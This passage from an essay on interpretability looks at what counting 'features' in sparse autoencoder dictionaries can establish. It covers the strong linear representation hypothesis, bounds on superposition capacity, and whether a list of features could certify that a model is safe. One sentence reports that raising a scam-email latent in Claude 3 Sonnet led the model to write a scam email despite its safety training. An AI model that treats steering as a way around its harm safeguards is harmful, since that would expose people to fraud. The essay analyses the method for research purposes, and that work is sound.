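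Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, examines what the plan has to assume in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak version, networks use directions to represent some or many of their features, and the strong version extends this to all or nearly all of them. Smith considers the strong version speculative, since finding many directions isn't much evidence that there is nothing else to find. A long enough catalogue would completely describe a model only if the strong version is true and each direction also has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Smith points out in the discussion under the essay that these assumptions are independent, since a network might use directions that nobody can understand, or understandable features in a more complicated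 format.

Whether the strong version holds for "all" features depends on what counts as one feature. Language models place the days of the week on a circle. This is a counterexample if the day is one feature, because it has no single direction, but not if the circle's two coordinates are separate features, because each has its own direction. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that one can often redescribe a non-linear representation as a linear one "with more exotic features". Lee and colleagues find the weak version hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some" features it covers.

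The requirement that each latent have a single meaning is also doubtful. Smith studied how small language models handle relative clauses and found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But many of them looked more specific when Smith examined the texts that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset. Someone who labels each latent once, from those texts, could miss what it does in a particular circuit.

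Defenders of enumeration can reply that they don't need the one true list. Elhage and colleagues also wrote that a list would make it possible to "fully cover network behavior, in a sense". Such a list must leave nothing out, but other lists could do equally well. An inspector with six latents can follow "blue" and "square" to the neuron that fires only when both are active, and from there to the dangerous output, while an inspector with nine can find the same behaviour by starting from a single latent. Of the three conditions for canonical units, this version of the plan requires completeness but not uniqueness or atomicity.

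This reply answers the worry about counting, but it makes the plan harder to carry out. Inspectors have to trace circuits as well as read labels, and the dictionary has to capture everything that matters. Templeton and colleagues report that their dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. They also trained the dictionaries without any of the specially formatted conversations used to fine-tune the model. Their dictionaries might therefore resemble the one with eight latents that rebuilds all its training data but fails on a green triangle. Elhage and colleagues say that safety claims need explanations that also hold for unfamiliar inputs.

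### "Orders of magnitude" more features

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Taken literally, this compares the number they found with a total. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, object that nobody has said precisely what a complete set of features would be.

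Most of the estimate still holds if we specify which concepts the dictionary should include. Templeton and colleagues searched for latents for cities, animals, foods and chemical elements, and found that a dictionary with $n$ live latents became more likely than not to include a concept once the concept made up roughly $1/n$ of the training text. They estimated that concepts that appear once in a billion tokens would require a billion live latents, about 80 times the 12 million they had. If the same pattern continues, concepts that appear once in a trillion tokens would require about 80,000 times as many as they had. The shortfall of "orders of magnitude" is then about two or about five, depending on how rare the concepts we want to include are.

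Templeton and colleagues used their estimate to argue that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model did, so researchers need more efficient methods. A target number of features is enough for this kind of planning, but it doesn't show how close researchers are to a complete list.

The larger figure also combines latents for new subjects with finer divisions of subjects that smaller dictionaries already covered. The smallest of their dictionaries had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes that seemed to have no counterpart in the smallest. Smith compares compiling ever longer catalogues to the method of a Jorge Luis Borges character who gives every number its own name and can't see why this is the opposite of a number system.

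### How many features a layer can store

Some results include a number of features, but that number only has to be fixed relative to a given list of features. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how many features $d$ neurons can hold under the linear representation hypothesis. They define a feature as a function $z_i$ that assigns a number to each text $\ell$, such as 1 if the text is about dogs and 0 if it isn't. These functions don't depend on any model. They then separate two requirements that researchers, including Elhage and colleagues, have often treated as equivalent.

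Linear representation requires the activation vector to be a weighted sum of one direction $a_i$ per feature:

$$f(\ell)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(\ell)\,a_i .$$

Linear accessibility requires a probe $b_i$ for each feature that reads its value to within an error $\varepsilon$:

$$|\langle b_i,f(\ell)\rangle-z_i(\ell)|<\varepsilon .$$

A network can meet the requirement for representation without meeting the one for accessibility, because a probe also picks up other active features. If we put the sum into the probe, we get

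$$\langle b_i,f(\ell)\rangle=\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j(\ell)\,\langle b_i,a_j\rangle ,$$

and every term with $j\neq i$ is interference. If at most $k$ features are active at once, with values no larger than 1, it is enough to keep each of these inner products below $\varepsilon/k$. Randomly chosen directions can do this if there are enough dimensions.

| Requirement | Number of neurons |
|---|---|
| Linear representation, with any method of reading | $O\left(k\log\frac{m}{k}\right)$ are enough |
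| Linear representation and linear accessibility | $O_\varepsilon\left(k^2\log m\right)$ are enough |
| Linear representation and linear accessibility | $\Omega_\varepsilon\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}\right)$ are necessary |

The first row is a classical result from signal processing, and the other two are new. The symbols $O$ and $\Omega$ leave out constant factors, which in the new results depend on the tolerated error. For a million features with ten active at a time, the three expressions come to about 115, 1,380 and 500 without those constants. The new bounds are close to each other, but both grow roughly with the square of $k$, while the classical one grows roughly in proportion to $k$. Linear reading therefore requires many more neurons when many features are active together. Even so, doubling the number of neurons roughly squares the number of features they can hold, so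 large-scale superposition is possible.

In all these bounds, $m$ is the length of a list that someone supplies. We can describe the coloured shapes with a list of six features, two active at a time, or a list of nine, one active at a time, and the theorems apply to both. "These neurons could store a million features" therefore means "they could store any million features of which no more than $k$ are active at once". This doesn't weaken Garg and colleagues' result, because they were asking about capacity, not how many features a trained network has.

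Linear accessibility can still count against a proposed list of features. In the network with separate directions for colours and shapes, linear probes read all six features without error. The list of nine also meets the requirement for linear representation, since each vector is one of nine combined directions. But a linear probe for "blue square" should give 1 for a blue square and 0 for a blue circle, a red square and a red circle. The sums that rule out a classifier for "blue square or red circle" also rule this out, and the probe must be wrong by at least a quarter for at least one of the four combinations. A probe with a threshold, like a neuron's, can identify blue squares perfectly. The list of nine therefore passes only if probes can have a threshold, even though Garg and colleagues show that a threshold hardly increases capacity.

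Their distinction between directions and probes also creates a problem for counting by similarity. Let $a_{\text{cat}}=(1,0)$ and $a_{\text{happy}}=(0.8,0.6)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The probes $(1,-\tfrac{4}{3})$ and $(0,\tfrac{5}{3})$ read the two features without interference, but a rule that merges directions with a similarity above 0.7 would count them as one.

### Effective features

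Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate an "effective" number of features from the activity of an SAE's latents. If latent $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the total activity over a sample, the number is

$$F=e^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i ,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the shares. $F$ is 1 if one latent accounts for all the activity, and equals the dictionary size if every latent has the same share. Four latents with equal shares give $F=4$. If one of them has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.56.

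The value 2.56 means that the activity is as spread out as if 2.56 latents shared it equally. It is not a count of the network's features, and the dictionary still has four latents. Bereska and colleagues also interpret $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. That claim is too strong, because four features that can vary independently need four dimensions, however little three of them are active.

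The value of $F$ depends on the dictionary. For nine equally common coloured shapes, $F$ is 6 if the dictionary has six latents and 9 if it has nine. Bereska and colleagues compare this to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. When they enlarged the dictionary on a simple artificial task, $F$ levelled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough but kept growing if the penalty was weak. They conclude that the absolute numbers depend on the SAE, but that one can compare networks measured with the same settings.

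Their main finding is such a comparison, and it concerns adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist inputs altered to cause errors. If overlapping features make a network vulnerable, as Elhage and colleagues suggested, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that in image classifiers it could increase it instead. With two classes, $F$ as much as doubled, while with ten it fell by up to 60%. Wide networks tended to gain effective features and narrow ones to lose them.

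This finding needs only a number relative to a method, but it can still depend on the framework even when every count uses the same settings. Suppose one layer receives all nine coloured shapes and another receives only red circles, green squares and blue triangles. With six latents, $F$ is 6 for both layers, but with nine it is 9 for the first and 3 for the second. For the adversarial tests, Bereska and colleagues used dictionaries four times the size of the layer and a single penalty strength. The conclusion would be safer if the rises and falls also appeared with other settings.

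### Claims about a single direction

Many interpretability claims don't involve the total number of features. Lee and colleagues distinguish between claims that a network's activations carry information and claims that the network uses it. Information about a feature is linearly present in a layer if weighted sums of the activations predict the feature with an average error below a stated tolerance. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and get the corresponding change in its output, because a classifier can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information.

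Both kinds of claim are about one feature, so their truth doesn't depend on how we count the others. Templeton and colleagues made both kinds about selected latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. They checked that the relevant concept was reliably present when a latent was active, and that changing the latent's activity had a relevant effect. For example, when they increased the activity of a scam email latent, the model could write a scam email despite its training to avoid causing harm.

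Such claims can fail for other reasons. Ronge and colleagues repeated the basic experiments with open SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and found that the effect of changing a latent depended heavily on the layer, the size of the change and the context. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that a feature's direction can drift between layers or languages. Researchers therefore have to specify where and when a direction has its effect, but not how many other directions there are.

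"There is no direction for deception" looks similar, but it's a claim about everything in the network. It belongs with the enumeration plan.

| Claim | What the author loses when we name the framework | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| We have checked all the features, and none is dangerous | Assurance about the network's behaviour | A fixed list, unless the dictionary leaves nothing out and the check includes circuits |
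| Nearly all features are directions | A claim about the network that doesn't depend on a chosen list | A fixed list |
| We are orders of magnitude short of all the features | The distance to a total, though not the forecast of cost | Fixed as worded, but relative for planning |
| A layer of $d$ neurons can store $m$ features | Nothing | Relative to a list |
| Adversarial training changes the number of effective features | Nothing, if other SAE settings give the same result | Relative to a method |
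| This direction carries information about a concept | Nothing | None |
| Changing this direction changes the model's behaviour | Nothing | None |

### Do researchers mean it literally?

Templeton and colleagues define features as the units of their SAE, so "34 million features" is an unproblematic description of a dictionary. But they also write that the model contains many more features than they have found. Since all the units of a trained SAE are already known, "feature" here must refer to something in the network. It must also do so when they suggest that networks may spread a single feature over several layers, because they trained each dictionary on only one layer.

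Yet the same paper questions the idea of a total, describes features and superposition as "a pragmatically useful theory" that researchers have hardly tested, and allows that some features may be curves or surfaces. It therefore does not treat it as certain that the network contains a fixed set of directions.

Elhage and colleagues are similarly cautious about definitions. They prefer the one based on neurons in large networks, but say they "aren't overly attached to it". But they also point out that we have no ground truth about the features of ordinary models, and suggest that a model without superposition might supply one. That suggestion makes sense only if there is a correct set of features to find.

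Smith doubts that many researchers would defend the strong hypothesis if someone spelled it out, but thinks it can still shape their methods. For example, researchers who rank latents by how well people can explain the texts that activate them assume that each latent has a meaning by itself. Similarly, a substantial share of the papers that Lee and colleagues classified relied on the "linear representation hypothesis" mainly to justify a choice of method. They counted 447 new papers that used this phrase in 2025, compared with 2 in 2022.

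The wording alone therefore doesn't show what a researcher is committed to. Someone who says "features" when describing a dictionary is speaking loosely and could say "latents" without changing the claim. But a researcher who offers a finished list of features as a reason to trust a model has to defend either the list or its coverage, and the hedges in these papers don't defend either.
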